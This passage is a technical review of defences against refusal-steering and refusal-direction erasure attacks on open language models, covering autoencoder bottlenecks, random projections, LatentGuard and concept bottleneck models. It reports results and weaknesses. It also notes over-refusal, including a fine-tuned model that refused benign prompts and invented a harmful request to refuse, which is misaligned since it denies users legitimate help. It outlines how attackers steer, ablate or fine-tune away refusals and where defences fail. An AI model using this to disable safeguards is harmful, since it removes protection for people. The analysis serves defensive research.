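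The outcome depended heavily on the model. Under attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 95% of harmful requests with the autoencoder and 3% without it, and adding the autoencoder lowered its GSM8K score by about three points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct refused only 23% with the autoencoder, and its GSM8K score fell by 54 points. Teo and colleagues attribute the protection to the lower number of dimensions, but some of their results are hard to explain that way.

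### Are wider models easier to steer?

Teo and colleagues start from the idea that language models represent abstract concepts as directions in their hidden states, and propose that this requires a wide hidden state. A wide model could then separate harmful from harmless requests along a single direction. That would help the model refuse harmful requests, but an attacker could exploit the same direction. If they are right, models become easier to steer as developers scale them up.

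To test the link with width, they compared models of different sizes on prompts about pleasant and unpleasant events, such as a message from a crush or someone who promises to meet and never turns up. They chose emotion because some of the small models had no safety-trained version. In the final layer of models with more than 3,000 dimensions, the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters when plotted along the two directions of greatest variation. In narrower models the clusters overlapped. Linear probes, which are classifiers that draw one flat boundary through the hidden states, were also clearly more accurate in models with more than 2,000 dimensions.

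However, these models came from different families and differed in depth, parameter count and training as well as width. A result about emotion also doesn't show that narrow models lack a refusal direction, and several evidently have one. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a removable refusal direction in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, the same width to which the autoencoder reduces Llama-2. Llama-3.2-1B is equally narrow. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that erase refusal directions from its weights, and the strongest produced an average harm score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

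Teo and colleagues themselves report steering an even narrower model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which has 896 dimensions. By their account, it separates harmful from safe requests less clearly than the larger models do. Steering still reversed its behaviour almost completely, making it refuse 1% of harmful requests and 91% of harmless ones.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that steering became weaker as models grew. The experiments had Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters choose between a refusal and a compliant answer, and measured how much steering changed the probability of refusal. The fitted curve implies a peak effect of about 0.21 for the smallest model and 0.08 for the largest, although the largest is twice as wide. A curve with three free parameters will fit almost any three points, so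 its shape means little. An attacker might also compensate by steering more strongly. Still, the trend is the opposite of what the width hypothesis predicts.

Labunets traces the refusal direction to training data instead. If every refusal in the data starts with the same token, such as "I", training pushes the hidden states for all harmful prompts in much the same direction. Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial weight. For the opening tokens of a set of refusals, it has a simple formula:

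stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The measure of variety in refusal openings is 1 if all refusals begin the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. In Labunets's experiments, more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank in the hidden states and made it harder to remove refusal by erasing one direction. All of these experiments used one model with one billion parameters, but they suggest that developers could make refusal less fragile without changing the model's width.

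A single direction also doesn't fully describe what safety training changes. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that safety training shifted the hidden states of Llama 3 8B along several orthogonal directions. One dominant direction governed refusal, and smaller ones represented other features.

### The complexity argument

Teo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect narrow layers to resist steering. It rests on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Suppose an attacker has N example prompts with hidden states x₁, …, x_N. Give each prompt a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the linear function w·x that agrees best with the labels, where the length of w is at most L. The complexity is the average agreement over all possible coin tosses:

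R = E[ max over w of (1/N) Σ σᵢ (w·xᵢ) ]

The best w points along the sum Σ σᵢxᵢ, so R equals L/N times the average length of that sum. Since the signs are random, the cross terms between different prompts cancel on average, and the average length is at most √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²). Teo and colleagues then assume that the hidden states follow a normal distribution. If each of the D coordinates has a variance of 1, then ‖xᵢ‖² averages D, and

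R ≤ (L/N) · √(ND) = L √(D/N), up to a constant factor

Halving D from 4,096 to 2,048 lowers this bound by a factor of √2. The group infers from this that a concept that occupied one direction in the wide space should spread over several in the narrow one, which would make an effective steering direction harder to find.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the bound limits how well linear functions fit *random* labels, and the difference between harmful and harmless requests is not random. If the two kinds of request form distant clusters, one dimension is enough to separate them. Safe Transformer's safety signal has only one dimension, and anyone with the weights can still flip it.

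Doubling the number of example prompts, N, lowers the bound exactly as much as halving the width does, yet extra examples help an attacker estimate a direction. In learning theory, low complexity normally helps whoever is fitting the function, because it limits the gap between performance on the examples and on new cases. An attacker who finds a direction that separates the examples therefore has more reason to expect it to work on other requests if the space is narrow.

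Halving the width to 2,048 dimensions does not make separation impossible. Brugere and colleagues point out that some direction can perfectly separate harmful from harmless prompts in any batch with fewer prompts than the hidden states have dimensions. In their tests, the attacker used only 600 prompts, 300 of each kind. The argument is a reason to try narrow layers, but evidence that they work has to come from experiments.

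### The random projection

The group tried two ways of reducing dimensions. One applies a random projection inside attention, where the inner products between queries and keys set the weights. In a single attention head of each affected layer, the group multiplied the queries Q and keys K by a random matrix Φ:

attention weights = softmax( (QΦ)(KΦ)ᵀ / √D )

In Llama-2, Φ shortens the vectors in that head from 128 numbers to 64. The matrix is random because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which says that a set of points can be mapped into a much smaller space while all distances between them stay nearly the same. Attention weights should then stay approximately the same too. The approximation is fairly rough at 64 dimensions, where an ordinary Gaussian projection gives a typical error of √(2/64), or about 18%, in a squared distance.

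Teo and colleagues fine-tuned the projected models on 256 harmful prompts paired with refusals, using a loss that penalizes departures from the original model's token probabilities. They projected every layer in Llama-2 and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT but only the last eight in Qwen2.

This design leaves the residual stream at full width and the other heads unchanged. The projected head's values also remain uncompressed. The projection changes only that head's attention pattern, so it is hardly an information bottleneck in the sense used in the earlier sections.

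### The autoencoder

The autoencoder is much closer to one. It takes the hidden state x after a chosen layer and computes

x′ = σ( x W_down W_up )

W_down is a D × K matrix that reduces the D numbers of the hidden state to K, and W_up is a K × D matrix that expands them back to D. The activation function σ then transforms each number. At every token position, the next layer receives x′ in place of x, with no residual connection around the module. All information about the prompt that reaches later layers must therefore pass through K numbers per token position, although this doesn't limit the number of bits unless the numbers are rounded.

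In the main results, K is half the original width: 2,048 of 4,096 for Llama-2, 1,536 of 3,072 for Gemma and 1,792 of 3,584 for Qwen2. The appendix's list of training settings has 64, 96 and 64. Those are the values for the random projection, so they may have been copied by mistake, and the appendix's comparison of layers again uses 2,048, which is described as half the width. The difference affects the theory, because reducing 4,096 dimensions to 64 would lower the complexity bound by a factor of 8, while halving them lowers it by a factor of 1.41.

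To train the model with the autoencoder in place, the group minimised a loss with two parts:

L = E_refusals[ −log π(y|x) ] + α · E_harmless[ −log π(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The first part trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, using the same 256 examples as the projection. The second part preserves the model's usefulness by training it on ordinary Alpaca prompts with the original model's answers. The weight α was 1 for Llama-2 and Qwen2 and 0.1 for Gemma. Gemma tended to learn to answer everything, even harmful prompts, so the group raised its number of refusal examples to 586. The results for Llama-2 barely changed when α varied between 0.8 and 1.2. Training Llama-2 took half an hour on four GPUs.

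### Refusals under attack

Teo and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Separately, they used Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier to label each answer to a harmful request as safe or unsafe. The table gives the results under steering as percentages, averaged over five runs.

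| Model | Version | Harmful requests refused | Answers to harmful requests judged safe | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Undefended | 3 | 14 | 100 |
| Llama-2 | Fine-tuned control | 55 | 35 | 99 |
| Llama-2 | Autoencoder | 95 | 97 | 30 |
| Gemma | Undefended | 41 | 55 | 62 |
| Gemma | Fine-tuned control | 0 | 54 | 75 |
| Gemma | Autoencoder | 82 | 83 | 41 |
| Qwen2 | Undefended | 11 | 18 | 91 |
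| Qwen2 | Fine-tuned control | 8 | 19 | 98 |
| Qwen2 | Autoencoder | 23 | 51 | 74 |

The controls in this table seem to have had the same two-part training as the autoencoder models, since the paper lists a value of α for them. On Llama-2, training alone raised refusals from 3% to 55%, and the autoencoder added 40 points. The autoencoder's advantage looks even larger in the safety ratings. The control refused 55% of requests but gave safe answers to only 35%, so at least a fifth of its answers must have contained a refusal phrase and still been unsafe. With the autoencoder, the two rates are nearly equal.

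The Llama-2 result also holds on other benchmarks and against another attack. Under steering, the model with the autoencoder refused 99% of harmful requests from AdvBench and 93% from HarmBench. When the attacker instead erased the refusal direction, the defended model refused between 94% and 99% of requests on the three benchmarks, compared with 5–7% for the undefended model.

Gemma's results are less consistent. Under steering, the control refused no requests, far fewer than the untouched model, so the 82-point gap between the control and the autoencoder model partly reflects how poorly plain fine-tuning worked. In one test of erasure, the autoencoder model refused 73% of AdvBench requests by phrase count, but Llama Guard 2 classified only 24% of its answers as safe. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, about half of the answers combined a refusal phrase with unsafe content.

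The autoencoder gave Qwen2 little protection. Under steering, it raised refusals of harmful requests by 12 percentage points over the undefended model, and the defended model refused only 8% of requests on HarmBench. It also lowered refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 85% without any attack.

The table's refusal rates for harmless requests were measured while the models were being steered towards refusal, so they don't show how often ordinary users would be refused. With the defence in place, steering still made Llama-2 refuse 30% of these requests. Without an attack, the autoencoder version of Llama-2 refused none of them, while Gemma's refused 7% and Qwen2's refused 3%. These are good results, but Alpaca instructions are easy to recognise as harmless, and the group did not use XSTest or a similar test.

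The random projection protected all three models about equally well. Under steering, they refused 89–94% of harmful requests, compared with 14–66% for their controls. But the projection also increased over-refusal. Without an attack, the projected Llama-2 refused 28% of the Alpaca requests, Gemma 25% and Qwen2 12%.

Under steering, Qwen2 refused 23% of harmful requests when its residual stream was half as wide, but 89% when the stream kept its full width and one head was altered in each of eight layers. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 showed the same order, refusing 54% with the projection, 19% in the control and 11% with the autoencoder. Narrowing the residual stream was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for protection.

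### The position of the autoencoder

Teo and colleagues also moved the autoencoder to other positions in Llama-2, keeping K at 2,048. The table shows the percentage of refusals under steering, with the layers numbered from 0 to 31.

| Autoencoder after layer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 30 |
| 3 | 91 | 75 |
| 10 | 67 | 78 |
| 15 | 63 | 96 |
| 20 | 64 | 97 |
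| 25 | 50 | 96 |
| 30 | 57 | 98 |
| 31 | 45 | 97 |

Most of the benefit disappears when the bottleneck is placed beyond the first few layers. With the bottleneck at layer 25 or later, the model did about as well as the control, which refused 55% of harmful requests. The row for layer 0 repeats the headline result, so the same prompts were used to choose the best position and to score it. This can inflate the score slightly, but the good scores on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest that it isn't a serious problem here.

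The complexity bound is the same for every row, so it cannot explain the pattern. Teo and colleagues suggest that later layers hold richer information, which compression would destroy, whereas an early bottleneck is followed by many layers that can adapt to the lost information. This could plausibly explain why early placement harms the model's abilities less, but it doesn't explain how the bottleneck stops an attack.

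The pattern of results is the opposite of what we would expect if the autoencoder worked by filtering out the attacker's change. Ali and colleagues found that steering refusal in Llama 2 worked best about 40% of the way up the model, or around the thirteenth of 32 layers. If the same is true of the defended model, the attacker's change enters well above an autoencoder at layer 0 and never passes through it. By then, a dozen layers have added their updates to the residual stream, and each can write to all 4,096 dimensions. An autoencoder after layer 20 could filter the change, yet it raised refusals only nine points above the control.

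Retraining is a more likely cause. The control already refused almost all harmful requests before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had little to correct. Inserting an autoencoder after the first layer disturbs the input to every later layer, so training has to rebuild the model's behaviour on the new representation. Refusal could then come to depend on many small differences instead of one large one. This effect would be strongest when the module sits early, as in the table, and may have little to do with K.

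A control with a full-width autoencoder would distinguish the two explanations. With K = 4,096, the module would disturb the model and require the same retraining, but would not force it to drop any dimensions. If this version also refused about 95% of harmful requests under steering, compression would not be the cause. If protection instead grew steadily as K fell from 4,096 to 2,048 and below, that would be good evidence for the group's hypothesis. The paper reports neither experiment, although each training run would take only half an hour.

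The effect of the random projection also depended on its position. Under steering, Llama-2 refused 94% of harmful requests with the projection in head 0 of each layer, but only 55% with it in head 16. With eight heads projected instead of one, the models refused between 88% and 99% of harmful requests, depending on where the block of heads began, but they also refused at least 83% of harmless requests under attack. In one case the perplexity of their answers rose above 12. Teo and colleagues conclude that models with too many projected heads end up refusing everything.

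### Whether safety stopped being linear

If Teo and colleagues' account of the mechanism is right, harmful and harmless requests should be harder to separate linearly in the defended models. They tested this by training linear probes on the final layer's hidden state at the last token. With either defence, probe accuracy fell in Llama-2 and Gemma, but only slightly in Qwen2. The small drop in Qwen2 is consistent with the autoencoder's poor protection of that model, but not with the random projection's strong protection.

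The group also plotted the hidden states along their two directions of greatest variation. The harmful and harmless clusters were distinct in the original Llama-2 and mixed together in the defended versions. These plots are weaker evidence than the probes because they show only a few directions. The undefended Gemma also seemed to mix the two kinds of request until the group added a third direction, which made the separation visible. The defended Gemma models still looked mixed in three directions, but a direction that wasn't plotted could separate them.

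The linear signal is unlikely to have vanished completely. The model computes the scores for the next token from the last hidden state with one normalisation and one matrix multiplication. If it opens most of its refusals with the same word and its other answers with different ones, that state must retain a fairly simple trace of the decision to refuse. The defences may have weakened the signal in the middle layers, where steering is most effective, but probes on the final layer cannot show this.

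Brugere and colleagues tested the underlying idea more directly. Their method, INSEP, adds no narrow layer. It fine-tunes a small adapter to reduce the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, which they define as

d = (difference between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering d just by shrinking its hidden states. Other loss terms train the model to keep the original model's refusals and helpful answers. At each step, the method selects the prompts that are still easiest to separate, so training concentrates on what an attacker could still use.

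On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, INSEP reduced the average harm score after erasure of the refusal direction from 0.80 to 0.05, with MMLU accuracy of 78.3% against 78.2% for the original model. Across eight models, it had the best average score of seven defences on a measure that combines harm, answer quality and MMLU. The attacker's examples came largely from the same public datasets as INSEP's training prompts, which may have helped INSEP, and the comparison did not include an autoencoder or a random projection. Even so, the results indicate that weakening the linear signal can protect a model without compression.

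### The effect on mathematics and other tasks

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Random projection | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 24.26 | 22.06 | 1.90 | 21.08 |
| Gemma | 50.64 | 39.80 | 14.78 | 45.41 |
| Qwen2 | 82.03 | 81.50 | 27.67 | 27.82 |

With the autoencoder, Llama-2 lost 13% of its original score, Gemma 10% and Qwen2 66%. The controls here are less useful than those in the steering test, because Teo and colleagues trained them with the settings used for the random projection. They trained these controls only on refusals, but trained the autoencoder models on harmless answers as well. The learning rates and the number of passes through the data also differed. For Qwen2, the control had 5 passes and the autoencoder model had 20.

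Gemma's autoencoder model scored 5.6 points higher than the control, but discarding half the dimensions is unlikely to have improved its arithmetic. More likely, training on refusals alone damaged the control, and the harmless answers in the autoencoder model's training data prevented the same damage. Compression could likewise have lowered Llama-2's score by more than the one-point gap to the control, with the better training data offsetting some of the loss.

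No such adjustment is likely to close the gap for Qwen2, which finished 54 points below its control. Longer training may account for part of the gap, but Llama-2 trained for even longer with its autoencoder and kept most of its score. Qwen2 also lost nearly all of its ability to turn questions into database queries. Its score for overlap with the correct query fell from 96.8 to 14.3, while the control scored 96.6. Its perplexity on The Pile, a large collection of varied text, rose from 7.8 to 53.3. Only its conversation summaries were as good as before. Teo and colleagues call the outcome unexpected and suggest a connection with the model's weak refusal scores. Perhaps training never fully repaired the damage from inserting the autoencoder, which would explain why the model gained little safety and lost so much ability.

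Llama-2's scores for database queries and summaries were almost unchanged, at 14.3 and 22.2, although it was already poor at the queries. Its perplexity on Alpaca text rose from 5.0 to 11.4, compared with 8.8 for the control, so the autoencoder did make it worse at predicting that text. Llama-2 also solves only a quarter of school mathematics problems, so its results give little indication of how compression would affect a stronger model. Of the three models tested, the best at mathematics lost by far the most, but three are too few to establish a pattern.

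The random projection did far more damage to Llama-2, leaving it almost no mathematical ability. Over-refusal can explain little of this. If the projected model had refused 28% of the problems, as it did with Alpaca requests, and solved the rest at its usual rate, it would still have scored about 17%. Teo and colleagues attribute the damage to information loss that accumulates from layer to layer. Qwen2, with the projection in only eight layers, kept most of its other abilities, scoring 82.5 on database queries and 31.4 on summaries, but its GSM8K score fell by two thirds.

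### Attacks that do not depend on a direction

An attacker can also try to get harmful answers from an open model by adding text to the prompt. Teo and colleagues tested this on Llama-2, using an automated search to find text that makes the model comply. The attack succeeded 42% of the time against the original model, 43% with the autoencoder and 53% with the random projection. The autoencoder therefore made no measurable difference. The projection may have made the model more vulnerable, but if the test used 100 prompts, as the steering tests did, the 11-point gap could be chance. The group acknowledges that its defences address linear attacks and may not work against others.

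They also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, which can greatly change the results. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, later added a strong false signal to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so that an attacker who looks for the refusal direction finds and removes that signal instead. The success rate of a standard automated attack fell from 88.7% to 18%. Against attackers who adapted over several phases, the worst-case rate was 65%, and it was only slightly lower, at 58%, for defences that rely on further training. An attacker who knows that a model contains an autoencoder could similarly look for several directions instead of one, and it is unknown whether Llama-2's 95% would hold against that.

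Harmful fine-tuning is a more basic problem, because anyone able to steer a model's hidden states can usually retrain its weights too. Brugere and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning under each of their seven defences. Harm scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. Teo and colleagues report no test of harmful fine-tuning, and neither of their designs was among the seven. The evidence for the autoencoder therefore covers only attackers who edit hidden states without retraining the model.

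## Latent codes with labelled safety concepts

The numbers in the latent code of Teo and colleagues' autoencoder have no assigned meanings, so an operator can't look up whether the model has classified a request as harmful or change only that classification. Other groups have trained part of a latent code to represent named concepts, such as "harmful query", and left the rest to carry task content. An operator could read the labelled part to see how the model has classified a request, or edit that part to change the response.

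These designs are based on concept bottleneck models, which classify an input using only a layer of human-readable concepts. Generating text takes far more information than a list of named concepts can hold, so the language-model versions also need an unlabelled part. But the unlabelled part can encode harmful content too, which is a form of leakage. The labelled part can then be accurate but have almost no effect on the output.

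### LatentGuard

In *LatentGuard*, Shu, Li and Li (2025) built a labelled code for Qwen3-8B and repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B. They first fine-tuned each model to explain its reasoning before it answered or refused. The harmful training prompts came from the SorryBench benchmark, along with variants that used known attack techniques. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses.

They then trained a variational autoencoder on activations from the feed-forward network in a middle layer. Like Alemi and colleagues' bottleneck, it has a noisy encoder and a KL penalty, but its decoder has to reconstruct the original activation. The code for each token contains 2,052 numbers:

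- 30 represent categories of prompt, such as violence or terrorism.
- 21 represent attack strategies.
- 1 indicates that the prompt is benign.
- 2,000 have no label.

A commercial firewall product supplied the labels for attack types and methods. The loss combines three terms:

L = 1.0 × reconstruction error + 0.2 × label error + 0.2 × KL penalty

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original activation and the decoder's output. The label error is the cross-entropy of the 52 labelled numbers after a sigmoid function turns each into a probability.

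The KL penalty probably doesn't make this a tight bottleneck. Shu and colleagues report that the penalty stayed below 1. If that were the total for a code, it could carry only about 1.4 bits on average, but identifying one of 30 equally common categories takes 4.9 bits. The figure is more likely an average for each number in the code, which would allow nearly 3,000 bits per token. The residual stream may also carry information past the code, since the autoencoder works on feed-forward activations.

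To control a response, the system encodes the activation, overwrites selected labelled numbers, and puts the decoded result in place of the original. For a strength α, the new values are

- +2α for a concept to amplify
- −2α for a concept to suppress

All other numbers stay the same. To force a refusal, the operator amplifies the attack concepts and suppresses the benign one. Reversing the signs favours an answer. The best results against attacks came at α = 2.5, which sets the numbers to +5 and −5. The sigmoid converts these to probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%.

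### How much the edits contributed

The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. AdvBench contains plain harmful requests. The adaptive attacks tailor the prompt to the model, PAP rewrites requests persuasively, and DRA disguises a request and gets the model to reconstruct it.

| Prompts | Qwen3: original | Fine-tuned | Edited | Mistral: original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
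| Benign | 0.0 | 41.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| AdvBench | 3.9 | 98.4 | 100 | 3.1 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Adaptive | 2.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 100 |
| PAP | 0.7 | 79.0 | 92.2 | 0.7 | 87.5 | 98.4 |
| DRA | 0.0 | 91.4 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 99.2 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the refusals of harmful prompts. On Qwen3, the edits raised the refusal rate by 13 points against PAP but by less than 2 on AdvBench. These rates had standard deviations of up to 10% over three runs, so the smaller gains could be noise.

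The edits' largest effect on Qwen3 was to undo damage from the fine-tuning. The original model refused no benign prompts, the fine-tuned model refused 41.4%, and editing brought the rate back to zero. In one example, the fine-tuned model was asked to describe the structure of an atom, but it added its own request about surgery without anaesthesia and refused that request, which suggests that the problem was not ordinary caution.

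The paper describes no automatic rule for choosing between the two kinds of edit. If the researchers amplified the benign concept for benign prompts and the attack concepts for harmful ones, the final columns show that the edits work in both directions, but not that the system can tell the prompts apart. In another example, a prompt asks about common circumstances in which elderly people fall down stairs. The fine-tuned model gave ordinary safety advice, but after the edit it refused and treated the question as a disguised attempt to plan harm. Shu and colleagues present this as an improvement, but it is one only if the prompt was an attack.

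A model's refusal rate also doesn't directly indicate its safety here. The original Qwen3 refused 3.9% of AdvBench prompts, yet Claude, acting as judge, gave its responses an average safety score of 0.89 out of 1. When Mistral was attacked with DRA, fine-tuning raised refusals from 0% to 85.9% but lowered the safety score from 0.92 to 0.78.

To measure usefulness, the group counted refusals of ordinary Alpaca prompts and computed a fluency score from perplexity. For benign prompts on Qwen3, fluency went from 0.85 to 0.79 after fine-tuning and to 0.97 after editing. They did not run XSTest, MMLU or GSM8K, so any loss of capability is unknown and could be substantial. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B that used features found without labels. Amplifying two of these features made the model refuse more unsafe prompts,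 but it also made the model refuse more safe ones and lowered its benchmark scores.

The group also did not test whether information about harm leaks into the 2,000 unlabelled numbers. The reconstruction term favours storing anything in them that helps rebuild the activation, including signs of harm. The KL penalty somewhat discourages storing the same information twice, but no term specifically separates the labelled and unlabelled parts. A classifier trained on the unlabelled numbers alone would show how much harm information they contain.

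The evidence that the labelled numbers represent their concepts is also limited. Shu and colleagues edited only those with more than 90% accuracy, but that threshold is easy to meet for rare labels. If 21 attack strategies were equally common, a classifier that never detected a particular one would still be right 95% of the time. Changing unlabelled numbers by the same amount would be a useful control, because a large enough change might cause refusals whatever the numbers represent.

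### Concept bottleneck language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) addresses leakage and covers both classifiers and text generators. The classifiers have no unlabelled part, and a user can delete a concept from one and see which predictions change. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from a classifier of Yelp reviews, 2,726 test reviews switched from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these complained about price.

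For text generation, they started from Llama3-8B and sent its last hidden state into two parallel layers. The concept layer has one neuron per concept, and the unlabelled layer handles everything else:

concept activations c = ReLU(ConceptLayer(h))

unlabelled activations u = UnlabelledLayer(h)

next-token scores = LinearLayer(c, u)

There is no connection around these layers, so the only way to bypass the concept neurons is through u.

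Suppose the model has to raise the score of a refusal word by 10 points when a request is harmful, and that c and u each contain a copy of the harm signal. The final layer could give a weight of 10 to the copy in c and ignore the one in u, or it could give a weight of 1 to the copy in c and 9 to the copy in u. Both versions make identical predictions, so they have the same token loss. But switching off the concept neuron removes the whole effect in the first version and only a tenth of it in the second. Sun and colleagues' loss favours the unlabelled route, because it penalises the weights from the concept layer but not those from the unlabelled layer.

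To block this route, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from u while training the unlabelled layer to defeat it. The full loss is

L = concept error + token error + λR(W) + L_detect + L_confuse

Here R(W) is the penalty on the concept layer's weights. L_detect is the classifier's prediction error, which only the classifier learns to reduce. L_confuse is Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the classifier assigns to concept k. This sum is lowest when the probabilities are all equal. After training, the group discards the classifier.

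Safe Transformer avoided the same problem by pairing every prompt with both an answer and a refusal. Sun and colleagues instead used ordinary labelled text, in which the concept and the content are correlated.

### The effect of blocking leakage

They tested the models on film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news (AGNews) and encyclopaedia entries (DBpedia). For each class, they set its concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, and generated text without a prompt. A separate classifier then checked whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The "Chance" column shows what the success rate would be if the neuron had no effect and every class were equally likely.

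| Dataset | Chance | Steering success without adversarial training | With it | Perplexity without adversarial training | With it | Perplexity of fine-tuned control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 50% | 57% | 82% | 59.2 | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | 50% | 69% | 95% | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AGNews | 25% | 52% | 85% | 17.9 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 7% | 21% | 76% | 35.1 | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Without adversarial training, the concept neurons identified concepts just as well but had much less control over the text. On DBpedia, adversarial training raised steering success from 21% to 76%, while detection accuracy stayed almost the same (99.3% without it and 99.2% with it). High detection accuracy therefore does not show that editing a concept will work.

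The steering gap measures leakage indirectly. A more direct measure would be the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the finished unlabelled layer. The linear adversary could miss a concept that u encodes nonlinearly, though a linear final layer can make only limited use of such an encoding. In a design like LatentGuard's, many nonlinear layers follow the code, so a linear adversary would protect much less well.

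The pretrained Llama3-8B measured the perplexity of the generated text. The control is a Llama3-8B that the group fine-tuned without the concept layers, so the figures don't give the total change from the unmodified model. The concept model's text had almost twice the control's perplexity on Yelp and 46% more on AGNews, but 9% less on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues consider these differences minor because disfluent text can reach a perplexity of around 500. On Yelp and AGNews, nearly all of the increase appeared without adversarial training, so inserting the layers raised perplexity more than removing concept information from u did. On SST2, however, adversarial training nearly doubled perplexity.

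They also built a chatbot with four concept neurons: two to detect benign and harmful queries, and two to make the response benign or toxic. It classified 99.96% of test queries correctly. Setting the response neurons had the intended effect 91.4% of the time, so an operator relying on them for safety would see about one failure in twelve. The test queries came from the same two datasets as the training queries, so, as with Safe Transformer, the model may have scored higher by recognising which dataset a query came from. Sun and colleagues' main experiments did not test jailbreaks or general ability. The model can still produce toxic responses, and anyone who can set the toxic-response neuron can request them.

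### Harm information in the unlabelled part

A harm label is harder to isolate than the topic of an encyclopaedia entry, partly because a model may represent harm in several places. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their representation of harmfulness. A labelled neuron that tracks refusal could therefore change while the model still represents the request as harmful, or the reverse.

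Harm also overlaps with legitimate content. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which the topic of a prompt from a toxicity dataset, defined as one of 20 groups of similar texts, predicted whether the prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy. An unlabelled layer that reveals nothing about toxicity would therefore have to lose some information about the topic. The concept layer can't restore that information if its only label is "toxic". Too little adversarial pressure on the unlabelled layer leaves a second route for harm, but too much removes knowledge that harmless answers need.

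It is sometimes possible to remove the unlabelled part altogether. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept layer of an image classifier with a written caption and classifies from that caption alone. Visual features can't bypass the caption, but the method works only if the caption contains everything the task requires.

### Training with a concept layer from the start

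The models described so far acquired their labelled codes after ordinary pretraining. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, had one throughout pretraining. It has 33,732 labelled concepts, from broad themes to narrow technical topics, and 101,196 unlabelled ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model learned some recognisable concepts without labels, including British spelling and typographic errors. It could presumably learn concepts related to harm in the same way.

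Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the concept module between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It divides each hidden state h into three parts:

h = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

The residual is the part of h that the concepts fail to reconstruct. The output layer receives the sum of all three, which always equals the original h. The module therefore does not limit information during normal use, and removing it from the finished model would not change the output. It influences the model through training, where randomly removing the residual encourages the model to rely more on the concepts for its predictions.

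An earlier company article, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, presented the module as a stricter bottleneck that all predictions had to pass through. Madsen and colleagues tested such a version at about 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data as a version with the residual. Without the residual, HellaSwag accuracy levelled off at around 31% instead of 36%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance, and the researchers kept the residual.

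It is less clear how much the concept module itself harms performance. Madsen and colleagues trained families of models with and without it on the same data, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations. For ordinary next-token models, the best achievable loss fell in proportion to C^−0.060 without the module and C^−0.070 with it, where C is the amount of computation. They conclude that the loss added by the module does not grow with scale. However, the steeper decline with the module may partly reflect unusually high loss in the smallest models, where the module accounts for 89% of parameters, compared with only 4% in Steerling-8B. Because the exponents differ, the gap in loss also varies with computation, so the results don't provide a single figure that would apply at 8 billion parameters.

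The paper compares Steerling-8B with six other open models, but not with an 8-billion-parameter model that had the same training and no concept module. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests, against 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 61.8% for LLaDA 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The six other models used different data and 2 to 16 times as much computation, so these gaps could have little to do with the concept module.

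Madsen and colleagues measured linear overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts. Their score, where lower is better, fell from 1.907 after pretraining to 1.546 after a further training stage, then rose to 2.863 after instruction tuning. Over the same period, the share of the output scores attributed to concepts rose to 89%, but this share includes both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it could rise even if the labelled ones became less important. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raised the related concern that the model might look interpretable even if the labelled concepts didn't causally affect its decisions.

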